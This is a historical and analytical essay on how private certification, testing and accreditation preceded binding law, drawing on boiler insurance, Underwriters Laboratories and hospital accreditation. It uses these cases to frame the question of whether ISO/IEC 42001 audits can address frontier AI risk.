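# Private accreditation and certification before binding law, from boilers and hospitals to ISO/IEC 42001 and frontier AI

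## What a private certificate says and how it can become law

Private certification is a form of safety checking in which a body outside government examines a product, person or organisation against a written standard and states that it conforms. Insurers began inspecting steam boilers in the 1860s, and surgeons began inspecting hospitals about half a century later. AI companies are the newest subject. In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and auditors now issue certificates against it. People disagree about how useful such a certificate is for addressing frontier risk, which is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human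 control. An audit might detect that kind of danger, or it might only show that a company follows its own procedures. Older cases can help answer this question, but comparing them requires a common vocabulary.

### Standard, inspection, certification, accreditation

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an older ISO/IEC definition of a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A performance standard for a water pipe might set the pressure the pipe must withstand and leave the material to the manufacturer. A design standard for the same pipe would prescribe copper of a certain gauge and diameter, ruling out stainless steel even if a manufacturer could make a better pipe from it. Carnahan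 and Phelps therefore favour performance standards where possible.

Inspection, testing and auditing produce evidence, but none of them is itself a certificate. Inspection means examining the thing itself and deciding whether it meets the requirements. Where the requirements are general, the inspector uses professional judgement, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field. Testing is narrower, in that a laboratory measures one or more characteristics by a set procedure. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page gives the fire extinguisher as an everyday example of inspection and the blood test as one of testing. An audit is a structured review of records and other information, and is the usual way to assess an organisation.

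Certification is the written statement that follows, provided a third party issues it. A third party must be independent of the supplier and have no interest in using the product. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a manufacturer that vouches for its own product is a first party, and its statement is called a declaration. A buyer who checks a supplier is a second party. An outside consultant who carries out a company's internal audit under the company's direction still counts as first-party, because the distinction depends on control. According to a note in the vocabulary, a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself.

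"Accreditation" is the most confusing term, because hospitals and ISO certifiers use it for different levels of oversight. In the ISO system, an accreditation body examines the certifier, and the certifier examines the company. ISO itself only writes standards and certifies no one. It also tells customers that accreditation is not compulsory, so a company can hold a certificate from a certifier that no accreditation body has examined. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies, at the top level, declare their own compliance with the relevant standard, and that many also undergo peer evaluation.

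In American health care, a private organisation such as the Joint Commission sends surveyors to the wards and accredits the hospital, which in ISO language would be certification. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the government agency that runs the federal health insurance programme Medicare, checks the accreditor by reviewing its standards and survey methods. An accredited hospital is therefore the counterpart of a certified company, not of an accredited certifier. The term "private certifier" covers hospital accreditors, testing laboratories and ISO certification bodies.

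### Procedure, product and result

A certificate can attest that a procedure exists, that a product passed a test, or that results in use are good, but it looks much the same in each case.

When a catering company holds a certificate to ISO 22000, a standard for managing food safety, an auditor has found that it has procedures for dealing with food hazards and that the staff carry them out. The certificate does not cover the food itself. ISO 22000 and ISO/IEC 42001 are both management system standards, which cover how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk, keeps records and corrects faults. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for bodies that certify management systems, such a certificate should demonstrate that the system conforms to the specified requirements, is effectively implemented, and can consistently achieve the organisation's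 "stated policy and objectives". But the organisation writes much of the policy, so a certificate can be accurate even if the policy leaves out a hazard and nobody examines it.

A test certificate for a water pipe records that a laboratory put a sample under pressure and the sample held. To extend that finding over months of production, certifiers repeat some of the checks, which is called surveillance. The US Federal Communications Commission, for instance, requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to obtain further samples, from the supplier or from the market, and to report on them every year. Carnahan and Phelps describe this arrangement as one way of keeping a certificate valid. These checks still test the device against the requirements and don't count the people harmed by a faulty one.

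For results, the everyday example is the water company's own record of how many of those pipes burst over ten winters. No one can have that record on the day of sale. The ISO/IEC vocabulary uses "verification" for confirming claims about results already obtained, so an outside body could in principle attest to them, but only after someone has spent years recording failures.

Inferring a good result from a certified procedure assumes that the procedure addresses the hazard, that staff keep following it after the audit, and that conditions in use resemble those it was written for. The certificate can be accurate even if any of these assumptions is wrong.

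### Who writes the rules and who pays the inspector

People who know the trade write most of the standards, and they often have to comply with them. A Yale Journal on Regulation symposium on *Engineering Rules*, a history of standard-setting since 1880, describes a "third way" of making rules, in which largely private professionals and businesses do the work voluntarily. At ISO and IEC, national member bodies take part through technical committees, and an international standard needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. The advantage is that a boiler engineer knows more about boilers than a legislator does. The drawback is that a requirement most of an industry finds expensive will be hard to get through a consensus process, however well its engineers understand the hazard.

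The organisation under inspection usually pays for the inspection. When it also chooses the certifier, the result is a client-pays conflict, because a certifier that finds too many faults can lose the account to one that finds fewer. The certification trade acknowledges this. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2011), the earlier edition of the rulebook for management system certifiers, calls the client's payment "a potential threat to impartiality" in clause 4.2.2. The document also lists other threats, including auditors reviewing their own consultancy work, trusting a familiar client too much, or fearing that the client will replace them. For certifiers that depend on one client or one dominant client, Italy's accreditation body, Accredia (2020), suggests closer surveillance and a look at their finances.

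Lytton and McAllister (2014), in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, describe how the conflict works in the food business. Manufacturers and retailers require a certificate, the supplier pays for it, and many suppliers want the cheapest one available. Some auditors respond by probing less and shading their risk ratings in the supplier's favour. Lytton and McAllister regard this problem as built into any system where the audited party pays, and name securities ratings and environmental audits as other examples.

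However, a certifier with a reputation to protect has a commercial reason to be strict, because its certificates sell only as long as people trust them. The strength of that reason depends on whether outsiders ever learn that an audit was lax, and they may not for years. The conflict of interest is also weaker when the inspector would bear the loss itself, as an insurer does when it inspects a boiler it has insured. Private certifiers and inspectors therefore have rather different incentives, depending on who would pay for a missed fault.

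These incentives now apply to a growing trade in checking AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market.

### How a private rule gains force

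A voluntary standard can become very hard to refuse, and it can do so without any legislature voting on it.

Insurance is the oldest route. An insurer can refuse cover to a business that ignores a rule, or charge it more. It can also decline the risk altogether. The law firm Fenwick reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, an American industry body that drafts standard policy wording (unrelated to the ISO that publishes standards), introduced an exclusion for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. An exclusion moves the risk back to the policyholder but provides no guidance on making an AI system safer. Other insurers want to use standards more directly. Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* describes turning ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI risk framework into inputs for the company's underwriting. This is a firm's account of its own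 product, and it leaves open how much a certificate changes the premium.

Large buyers can do the same through contracts. Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third Party Food Safety Audits* (2014) describes how the world's major retailers came to require proof of compliance from growers, packers and manufacturers. Auditing companies hired by the suppliers were inspecting many thousands of food operations a year, possibly more than governments could manage. Sigman (2025), an auditor at the certification firm Schellman, writes in *ISO 42001* that Microsoft's supplier programme similarly requires certification to the standard for some high-risk uses of AI. A supplier may lawfully refuse, but it then loses Microsoft as a customer.

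Courts give private rules force after something has gone wrong. In November 1960, 18-year-old Dorrence Darling broke his leg in a college football game, and a doctor at Charleston Community Memorial Hospital in Illinois put it in a plaster cast. His toes swelled, turned dark and went cold. Two weeks later he moved to another hospital, where surgeons eventually amputated the leg below the knee. Darling's lawyers showed the jury the national standards for hospital accreditation, along with state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws. The hospital argued that it owed only the care customary among hospitals in its community. In 1965 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a $110,000 judgment against it. The court held that the standards had helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital should have known, but did not settle the question of negligence.

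Compliance does not settle it in the defendant's favour either. New Mexico's model jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, treats compliance with industry standards as evidence of ordinary care, but not as conclusive evidence. The Illinois judges relied on Judge Learned Hand's 1932 opinion in the *T. J. Hooper*, a case about a tugboat. Hand warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

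Breaking a statute is usually worse for a defendant than breaking a private standard. Kritchevsky (2018), in *What Does Law Have to Do With It?*, compares two hotels where a child drowns in an unfenced pool. If a state or local law required the fence, most American courts treat the violation as negligence in itself, or "negligence per se", and the jury decides only whether the hotel broke the law and whether that caused the death. If only a private body's guidelines called for the fence, the jury weighs the breach with the other evidence. Kritchevsky finds no clear explanation for the difference, which is odder still because the first case to use the term "negligence per se", in Pennsylvania in 1841, was about a ship anchored at night without customary lights that no statute required. Today, violating a private standard is treated like violating a statute once a legislative body has ratified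 the standard.

When governments turn a private standard into law, they often do it by citing the standard. In what Bremer (2022) calls incorporation by reference, a US federal agency identifies a published standard in its regulation without reprinting it, and the standard's text becomes binding. Anyone who wants to read that part of the law has to find the standard separately. Legislators and agencies can also require the private check itself. US rules require independent third-party testing of children's products, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission backs this requirement with penalties, import surveillance and recalls.

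Deemed status lets a private inspection replace a public one. CMS's *Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* page lists nine private accreditors whose approval can count as meeting Medicare's health and safety conditions. Each must have standards at least as strict as Medicare's and survey methods comparable to those of the state agencies that would otherwise inspect. Accreditation is voluntary for hospitals, according to CMS's *Accreditation of Medicare Certified Providers & Suppliers*, but it exempts them from routine state surveys. Under the eCFR's *General rules for a CMS-approved accreditation program for providers and suppliers*, the accreditor formally only recommends deemed status, and CMS grants it. For some services, such as MRI scans outside hospitals, private accreditation is a condition of payment, with no state survey as an alternative.

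### Three dates for each hazard

Determining whether private rules preceded government ones requires three dates for each hazard: when someone first documented it, when a private rule first covered it, and when binding law did. Suppose engineers publish on a defect in 1900, an insurer writes a rule against it in 1910, and a statute follows in 1930. The insurer acted twenty years before the law, but ten years after the defect was documented. Comparing the private rule only with the law makes the private body look better than it should whenever the legislature is slow, and an entire industry can be late, as Hand noted in his remark about the lagging calling.

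Dates are not enough, because a rule can cover a hazard on paper without catching any cases of it. It also matters whether inspection against the rule found real cases, such as cracked boilers, dangerous wards or products that failed, and what exactly the rule covered. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose safety standard deals only with the cord and leaves out the heating element. Someone going through the archives could easily record coffee pots as covered when only the cord was.

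This yardstick can mislead, mainly because prevented disasters leave few records. A burst boiler leads to an inquest, newspaper reports and perhaps a lawsuit, while one that an inspector condemned in time leaves at most a line in an insurer's ledger. ISO/IEC's 2011 rules for management system certifiers also require them to keep a client's proprietary information confidential, so many of the faults that auditors find and companies fix never become public. The surviving evidence therefore tends to make private certifiers look worse than they were. Their own publicity has the opposite effect, since they can claim credit for preventing accidents that would not have happened anyway.

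A long delay between a private rule and a law is also hard to interpret. A legislature may wait thirty years because the private rule was working, or because the industry used the rule to argue that no law was needed. Certified companies may also have better records mainly because careful companies are more likely to seek certificates, rather than because of inspection. Where they exist, comparisons with similar uncertified organisations help separate these two effects.

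This yardstick is even harder to apply to frontier AI. The date of knowledge for a boiler usually comes from an explosion, but for an AI model that might help someone build a biological weapon, it has to come from tests and forecasts, which people can dispute more easily than an explosion.

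## Insurers, engineers and surgeons write safety rules before governments, 1866–1965

The government inspected boilers on American rivers before any American insurer did. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven steamboat explosions killed more than seven hundred people in the eight months before Congress passed the act. An 1838 law had done little. The new one set standards for boiler construction, safety valves and operating pressures, and the Treasury hired inspectors to apply them. The act also barred officials from issuing papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply.

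Explosions then fell sharply. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and steamboat traffic, finds that the 1852 law had a large early effect. But it finds that boilers had become steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and that the government's research on boilers may have done more good than its rules.

*State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* describes how Parliament dealt with boilers on passenger ships and trains but never set up regular inspection of factory boilers, despite many deaths and frequent demands for action. In the United States, no state had a boiler code until 1907. Perhaps legislators found it easier to act for passengers than for employees. These gaps left room for private inspectors of factory boilers.

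### Boilers

The idea of boiler insurance came from England. After a disastrous explosion in 1854 and a public meeting, steam users in Manchester formed an association in 1855 to prevent explosions, mainly by inspecting boilers. It paid nothing when one blew up. Fitch suggests in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916) that this omission may have led to the founding in 1859 of the Vulcan company, the first to sell insurance together with inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now HSB, brought the combination to America. It dates its founding to 30 June 1866.

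Hartford charged between 1% and 1.5% of the sum insured each year, with a minimum of $30. Fitch's example is a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover, which would have paid $40. When Fitch wrote, about half of all premium income went to inspection. Boiler insurers were therefore selling inspection at least as much as insurance. Fitch warned them against economising on it, because any real saving risked a proportionally larger rise in losses.

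On an external inspection, the inspector checked that the gauges, safety valves and other attachments worked. On an internal inspection, he examined the inside of the boiler, which had to be out of service. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed Hartford's figures for one February early in the company's life. Inspectors made 180 visits covering 332 boilers, with 261 external examinations and 84 internal ones, so most of the boilers were not examined internally that month. They also tested 18 boilers hydraulically, raising the pressure with water to see whether the boiler held.

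Inspectors still found many defects. Fitch reproduces a table from Hartford's magazine, *The Locomotive*, that lists 1,685,920 defects found over the decade to 1915, 184,240 of them dangerous. In 1915 alone, inspectors found 1,489 overloaded safety valves, 3,371 fractured plates or heads, and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. These are the company's own counts, and nobody can say how many of those boilers would have burst. However, an overloaded safety valve is a real hazard, and finding one required a visit to the boiler house, so the insurers have a good record of catching actual hazards.

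Hartford also wrote rules, developing its "Hartford Standards" in 1888, according to a timeline from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them a year later as the Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications. The industry had a written private standard about eighteen years before the first state code.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion brought down a wing of the building with about 200 people inside, and fire followed within minutes. Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler. Its own account, published in *The Locomotive* the next month and reprinted on an internet forum as *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010), puts the toll at 58 dead, most of them burned beyond recognition, and 117 injured.

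An inspector first examined the boiler in the maker's shop in October 1891 and tested it with water at 150 pounds per square inch. Inspections continued for as long as the factory used it. On 28 December 1904 an inspector examined the inside, found no defects and pronounced the boiler perfectly safe. As far as the records show, nobody fired it again until the day before it exploded.

The cause was almost certainly a crack in a lap seam. To form the shell of a lap-seam boiler, the builder bends a plate into a cylinder, lays one edge over the other and rivets through both. A crack can start on the hidden faces where the edges touch and spread through most of the metal before an inspector can see it from inside or outside the boiler. There may be no leak until the crack breaks through or reaches a rivet hole.

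At the inquest, five boiler experts, two of them state inspectors and three employed by insurers, agreed that no known test could reveal such a crack. C. E. Roberts, a Hartford manager, said the same during the investigation, according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said that any moral responsibility lay with the man who had devised that type of boiler.

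Hartford's defence answers the charge of careless inspection, but not the harder question of why it insured a seam it knew to be dangerous. *The Locomotive* called lap-joint cracks "well-known sources of danger", for which inspectors searched diligently. An *American Machinist* report from several years earlier, reprinted by Farm Collector, describes an insured boiler in Rochester, New York, that burst at a joint with a fracture hidden behind brickwork while the insurer's inspector was in the room, chatting with the boiler tender. If inspectors could not find such cracks, an insurer could still refuse to cover lap seams, or charge so much for them that factories bought boilers with butt joints, in which the edges of the plate meet and a strap is riveted over them. Hartford insured the Grover boiler from the start, although it was built with lap seams in 1891, two years after the manufacturers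 adopted Hartford's standards. A company that refused such boilers would presumably have lost customers to its competitors.

The factory's chief engineer, David Rockwell, seems to have been less confident in the old boiler than the inspector was. Derek Canavan, a Brockton teacher and museum curator, writes in the National Board's magazine that Rockwell distrusted it and used it only reluctantly. People said this after the explosion, so hindsight may have influenced their accounts. The magazine also reports that 150 people were injured and that the boiler overheated. Overheating fits badly with the physical evidence. Massachusetts law already required boilers to have a soft metal plug that would melt if the water fell too low, and investigators found this one intact.

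As that plug indicates, the state had some boiler law before 1905. The legislature passed *An Act To Regulate Steam Engineering* in 1895, and a document in the state's digital archive shows that the Massachusetts District Police had a boiler inspection department under the same act. But Massachusetts lacked a full set of rules for building boilers.

A second explosion helped bring about a state boiler law in Massachusetts. *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906* (Austin, 2012), a forum post with newspaper cuttings, describes a factory boiler in Lynn that burst before seven in the morning, when few people had arrived. The governor raised boiler safety in his address the following month. Manufacturers objected to what they called "needless government interference", and Ahern credits the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) with helping to overcome their opposition. In 1907 Massachusetts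 passed its act on the operation and inspection of steam boilers. Another bill before legislators, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return* (1907), would have required insurers to send their inspection results to the chief of the state's District Police.

A five-man Board of Boiler Rules wrote the technical part and published it in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* says the society itself assembled the board, but *Engineering History* and the National Board both describe it as the state's creation. The first rules were brief, capping the pressure in cast-iron boilers at 25 pounds per square inch and giving guidelines for plugs and rivets.

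The current text of the Massachusetts General Court's *Persons authorized to inspect boilers* still lets insurance companies' inspectors carry out the inspections that the state requires. Under the General Court's *Reports as to boilers not inspected by insurers*, an owner doesn't have to report a boiler to the state while it is under an insurer's "periodically guaranteed inspection" but must do so at once if the insurer stops inspecting. This arrangement closely resembles the deemed status that Medicare later gave to hospital accreditation.

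Other states followed with their own rules. In May 1910 three boilers exploded at once at a tin-plate works in Canton, Ohio, killing at least fifteen people, according to a Farm Collector article on the state's boiler law. A history from the California Department of Industrial Relations lists Ohio as the second state to adopt boiler rules, after Massachusetts, and Michigan as the third. A boiler legal in one state might be illegal in the next, which made business difficult and expensive for manufacturers.

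The pressure for a national code came partly from the industry that had complained about interference. ASME records that its president, Edward D. Meier, proposed the code in 1911. Meier also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. John A. Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee, whose members included professors and an insurance engineer. The committee produced the *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914), a book of 114 small pages that ASME published as its first code in 1915. It covered the construction of stationary boilers and their safe working pressures. According to one steam enthusiast's reply to the Brockton reprint, this code first made butt-strap seams compulsory in new American boilers.

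The same enthusiast thinks the engineers were wrong to blame lap seams. In this view, the cracks started because makers punched the rivet holes, which hardened the surrounding metal, and lap seams with drilled holes were perfectly safe. But anyone can see a butt strap on a finished boiler, while nobody can see how the maker cut the holes. This is a hobbyist's argument and hardly settles the metallurgy. Still, for any certifier, a good rule covers something inspectors can check, which may be only a stand-in for the hazard itself.

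American legislatures took from a few years to ninety years to make boiler rules binding. The New York State Industrial Commission's *Rules for the construction, installation, inspection and maintenance of steam boilers* (1917) took effect in stages in 1917 and 1918. In California, western manufacturers worried that they would lose the market to eastern ones if the state adopted the ASME code. South Carolina, the last state without a boiler law, passed one in 2005, on the twentieth attempt in thirty years. Commercial users had opposed the earlier bills, chiefly because they did not want rules for other pressure vessels, which the 2005 act exempts. A few weeks before the act passed, a boiler explosion in Columbia killed Tommy Jarvis, a 47-year-old boiler operator. His family called the governor's office to urge him not to veto the bill.

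Private bodies acted well before governments on the ordinary hazards of factory boilers. People had known about explosions for decades when Hartford began inspecting in 1866, but that was still about thirty years before Massachusetts had a boiler inspection department and forty before the first state code. Private bodies did much worse on hidden seam cracks. Insurers knew about the danger before the Brockton explosion, but they kept accepting the design and relied on an inspection that could not find the fault. The national private code came seven or eight years after the Massachusetts rules, and a man who had served on the state's board led the work on it.

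### Electricity

Electric light reached American cities in the 1880s, and fire insurers had to estimate how much fire damage it might cause. William Henry Merrill, a young graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, inspected wiring for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, describes how Merrill proposed testing electrical equipment before it went on sale. The Boston Board rejected his proposal.

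Merrill got a second chance in Chicago. The World's Columbian Exposition of 1893 had miles of new wiring in buildings of plaster and jute, and in 1892 insurers considered refusing to cover it. The threat led Daniel Burnham, the fair's director of works, to strengthen the fire department and water supply and adopt stricter inspections than he had planned. The underwriters brought Merrill from Boston to examine the wiring and exhibits, and they agreed to write the policies partly because of those inspections.

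Accounts differ on how well this worked. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair ran without a major electrical fire. The authorised history says that electrical fires persisted but were few. Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955) calls fires from the lamps and wiring commonplace. The worst fire of that summer, at the Cold Storage Building, had a different cause. Twelve firemen died there, most of them when a smokestack collapsed, and an investigation blamed the smokestack's design.

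Merrill opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a fire patrol station in Chicago in 1894, with money from insurers and some manufacturers and $350 worth of equipment. The first test, dated 24 March 1894, was of an asbestos paper whose maker called it fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbent, so it could not serve as electrical insulation. The next year the bureau ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. It became Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901.

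A safe switch can still start a fire if it is wired badly, so insurers, engineers and the electrical trades also needed rules for installation. In 1897 they published the first National Electrical Code, a private document that became law city by city, through ordinances that municipal inspectors could enforce. The code covered a building's wiring, and the Laboratories covered the devices connected to it. In 1914 the Laboratories, the National Board of Fire Underwriters (the insurers' national body) and the National Fire Protection Association agreed in writing that all three would cooperate on installation rules and that the Laboratories alone would judge whether a device was suitable.

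A manufacturer who wanted approval began by filing a description of the product. The Laboratories replied with the number and sizes of samples it needed, usually one for a large device and many for a small one. Engineers travelled to anything as big as an industrial generator, and the manufacturer paid their fares. Tests took from ten days to six months, and in 1916 the average was a month. Engineers tried to reproduce hard use and then exceed it until the product failed. They burned roofing in artificial gales, and heated safes and dropped them. By the 1950s they were also leaving flatirons running for 500 hours and twisting heater cords thousands of times.

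A product that passed the engineers' tests still needed approval from a council of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, who reviewed the findings. Schulte (2012), in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill says the council then had twenty-two members, including S. W. Stratton, director of the federal Bureau of Standards. If the council agreed, the Laboratories sent the result to insurers and its branch offices and "listed" the product, adding it to a published list of items that had passed. The authorised history, which draws on the historian Scott Knowles's *The Disaster Experts* (2011), says that Knowles and others see the councils as an important step in American risk prevention. The councils gave insurers, who would pay for fire losses, a veto over the findings of the Laboratories, which took fees from manufacturers.

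The Laboratories reported that about half of the products passed. Manufacturers paid whatever the result, and the Laboratories refused to act as a consulting engineer for products that failed. A manufacturer could read the relevant standard, change the product and pay for another test.

Merrill thought testing a product was easier than making sure later ones matched it. "A laboratory test of a sample ware is, of itself, insufficient," he told fire-protection engineers in the 1914 speech, because a manufacturer can submit one good sample and then produce something worse. Competition encourages this, since the cheaper product wins. So inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, some of them daily, and compared the output with the sample that had passed. Products that matched got a label. For some industries, the Laboratories also took back labelled goods after months or years of use and retested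 them. It had issued a few thousand labels when the service began, about nine years earlier, and 40 million in 1913. By then, 60% of its work took place outside its own laboratories.

This went well beyond inspecting boilers one at a time, and it addressed two of the reasons a certified product might still be unsafe. Factory visits showed whether production had drifted from the sample, and retesting used goods showed whether the laboratory had guessed correctly about conditions in people's homes. Few later certifiers have done as much, although some listed products still failed.

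The Laboratories made enemies when it refused to list products, because insurers and building owners might avoid unlisted goods even though manufacturers could still sell them. In correspondence with Merrill, C. F. Shallcross of the insurers' National Board worried about being drawn into lawsuits, and mentioned a dispute over wire, a "hose suit" and another suit involving Milburn Acetylene. The danger for an insurers' association was that a rejected manufacturer would accuse the whole insurance industry of shutting it out of the market. Merrill, in turn, objected that the National Board was telling newspapers it made large annual contributions to the Laboratories, a claim Merrill said the published accounts did not support.

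In 1917 the Laboratories separated financially from the insurers because Merrill wanted independence from them. It then relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested, which created a client-pays conflict. By 1955, according to Popular Electronics, it had no other income for its testing work. The pressure to approve products was limited because the fee was due whatever the result, insurers still sat on the councils, and a label was worth paying for only if fire insurers trusted it. But nearly all the evidence that these safeguards worked comes from the organisation itself, whose history calls its label's credibility "incorruptible". Its figures count tests and labels but do not compare fires in buildings that used labelled goods with fires in buildings that did not.

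The three dates are closer together for electrical fires than for boilers. By 1892 insurers were alarmed, the bureau began testing in 1894, and the code appeared in 1897. City ordinances followed at different speeds. The private bodies acted quickly because insurers both noticed the fires and paid for them.

The Laboratories' record on asbestos is embarrassing. Merrill's bureau rejected that first sample as an insulator but confirmed that it would not burn, and the authorised history accepts that the work of the Laboratories and other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. People who inhaled its fibres while mining, making or removing it died. The history adds that asbestos saved many lives from fire, which may well be true. The engineers had tested the material properly, but only for fire hazards.

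### Hospitals

The surgeons had more personal reasons. In 1912 a national congress of surgeons called for standardising both surgeons and hospitals. The call to standardise surgeons led to the founding of the American College of Surgeons in 1913. Applicants had to show years of hospital training and practice after graduation, and the College presented its membership as a list of surgeons patients could safely go to. To judge applicants, the College needed records of their operations, but many hospitals kept no usable ones. A surgeon's reputation also suffered when the hospital had no laboratory to confirm a diagnosis, or let anyone with a licence operate.

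The hospital programme began in 1918, after several years of study. *Hospital Standardisation*, a 1926 newspaper report, says the College had gathered a vast amount of information and found marked deficiencies in the service patients received. It also says the resulting standard fitted on one page.

The Minimum Standard, as the College called that page, had five parts. Doctors practising in the hospital had to form an organised staff. Staff members had to be licensed medical graduates, competent and of good character. They could not take part in fee splitting, in which a surgeon secretly paid another doctor for sending patients. The staff had to adopt rules for its work, meet at least once a month and review its cases. The hospital had to keep a complete record for every patient, from the first complaint to the condition on discharge and any follow-up. It also needed a clinical laboratory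 and an X-ray department under competent supervision.

These demands were sensible, and some of them directly concerned patient safety. A surgeon who has paid for a referral has a reason to operate even if the patient doesn't need surgery. A laboratory can show that an organ the surgeon removed was healthy. A monthly meeting makes it harder for deaths among one doctor's patients to go undiscussed, if colleagues are willing to raise them.

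The Minimum Standard covered organisation, equipment and paperwork. It set no limit on deaths or infections, so a hospital could lose many patients and still meet all five parts. This was a choice, because surgeons knew of an alternative. Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who had led the early work on hospital standardisation, wanted every hospital to follow each patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, find out why if it had not, and publish the results. The standard required records and reviews but did not require hospitals to publish anything.

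The American College of Surgeons believed that its measures gave some indication of results. An excerpt from its *Yearbook* compares such indicators to figures on a barometer, which would show how efficient a hospital was and how safe for patients. But nobody had checked the measures against hospitals' results, as people had checked barometer readings against the weather, and researchers began to do so seriously only in the 2000s.

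The College ran the programme largely by itself for three decades, but the work became too much for one organisation. In 1951 the College joined with the American College of Physicians, the American Hospital Association, the American Medical Association and the Canadian Medical Association to form the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals. The new body belonged to the doctors who worked in hospitals and to the hospitals' association. Neither patients nor insurers, who had sat on the Laboratories' councils, had a comparable place in it.

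States were the first to regulate hospitals by law, through licences whose requirements varied a good deal. In 1965, the year of the Darling ruling, Congress created Medicare and needed a way to decide which hospitals to pay, but the federal government had no corps of inspectors ready to visit them all. The Medicare law named the Joint Commission and treated the hospitals it accredited as meeting nearly all of the programme's conditions. The law also barred the government from setting conditions higher than the Commission's comparable ones. Congress lifted this restriction in 1972.

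The surgeons had a private standard some 47 years before the federal one, but that lead is less impressive because Medicare relied on the Joint Commission's inspections as well as its rules. State officials, by contrast, could read and amend the boiler engineers' code and enforce it with their own inspectors. For seven years, Medicare also let the Commission's standards limit how strict the public ones could be. Medicare was therefore unlikely to tell an accredited hospital about a hazard the Commission had overlooked.

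### What each motive left out

Boiler insurers paid when a boiler failed, which helps explain why half the premium went on inspection, but their policies covered only part of the harm. Hartford's early policies covered fixed sums on the boilers, machinery and buildings, and excluded deaths and injuries. Until a few years before Fitch wrote, underwriters considered about $5,000 the proper average cover for a boiler. The property loss at Brockton came to about $250,000. An insurer with the usual limit would have borne a small fraction of that, and the dead workers' families a great deal more. Fitch noted that larger policies and new laws on compensation for injured workers were beginning to close this gap, so the insurers' financial motive to prevent explosions was growing partly because of legislation.

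Insurers also had little influence over boilers they did not insure. Sawmills and similar woodworking plants had more explosions than street railways and power companies, partly because they maintained their boilers poorly. Most railway locomotives had no boiler insurance, and their record was even worse. Their explosions wrecked trains, caused many casualties and did hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage.

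Some hazards fell between boiler insurers and fire insurers. The fire companies had covered the Grover factory at a rather low rate, and the building had automatic sprinklers. It also had oil-soaked floors, naphtha on the premises and open gas jets burning in the workrooms. When the boiler exploded, it broke the sprinkler pipes. The boiler inspector had looked at the boiler and the fire underwriters had looked at the building, but it seems that neither had planned for a boiler explosion disabling the sprinklers.

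Fire underwriters cared about losses that showed up quickly and could be traced to a product. An insurer paid for a shop burned down by a faulty socket the same year, but no fire policy covered deaths from asbestos, which came decades later. The Laboratories extended its work to burglary, car accidents and other hazards as new kinds of insurer took an interest, but mostly to hazards that someone already insured. Its label also meant less than many buyers supposed. Popular Electronics explained that an approved radio was unlikely to start a house fire but could still be of poor quality.

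Surgeons did not pay for a bad hospital as insurers paid for a fire, but they had their professional standing to protect. This made them strict about who could practise and about fee-splitting, because offenders embarrassed the other surgeons. It gave them less reason to write rules about nursing, and the five parts of the Minimum Standard contain none, although nurses were with patients for most of the day. The Standard also did not cover fire or building safety. Publishing results would have threatened the College's own members, including the competent ones, since even good surgeons lose patients.

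Governments sometimes acted where no private body had a strong reason to. Not long before Fitch's paper, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, had taken control of the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers. Fitch, who worked among insurers and had no obvious reason to flatter a regulator, reported a noticeable fall in explosions within a year or two.

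## Listed products fail and governments begin to check the testers, 1965–2023

When copper ran short in the mid-1960s, American builders began using aluminium for the circuits that feed wall outlets and light switches. The industry based the design of its outlets and switches on copper systems, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. Anaconda Company*, a 1979 appeals court opinion on OpenJurist. Builders installed this wiring in at least 1.5 million homes before the industry wrote new performance standards for it.

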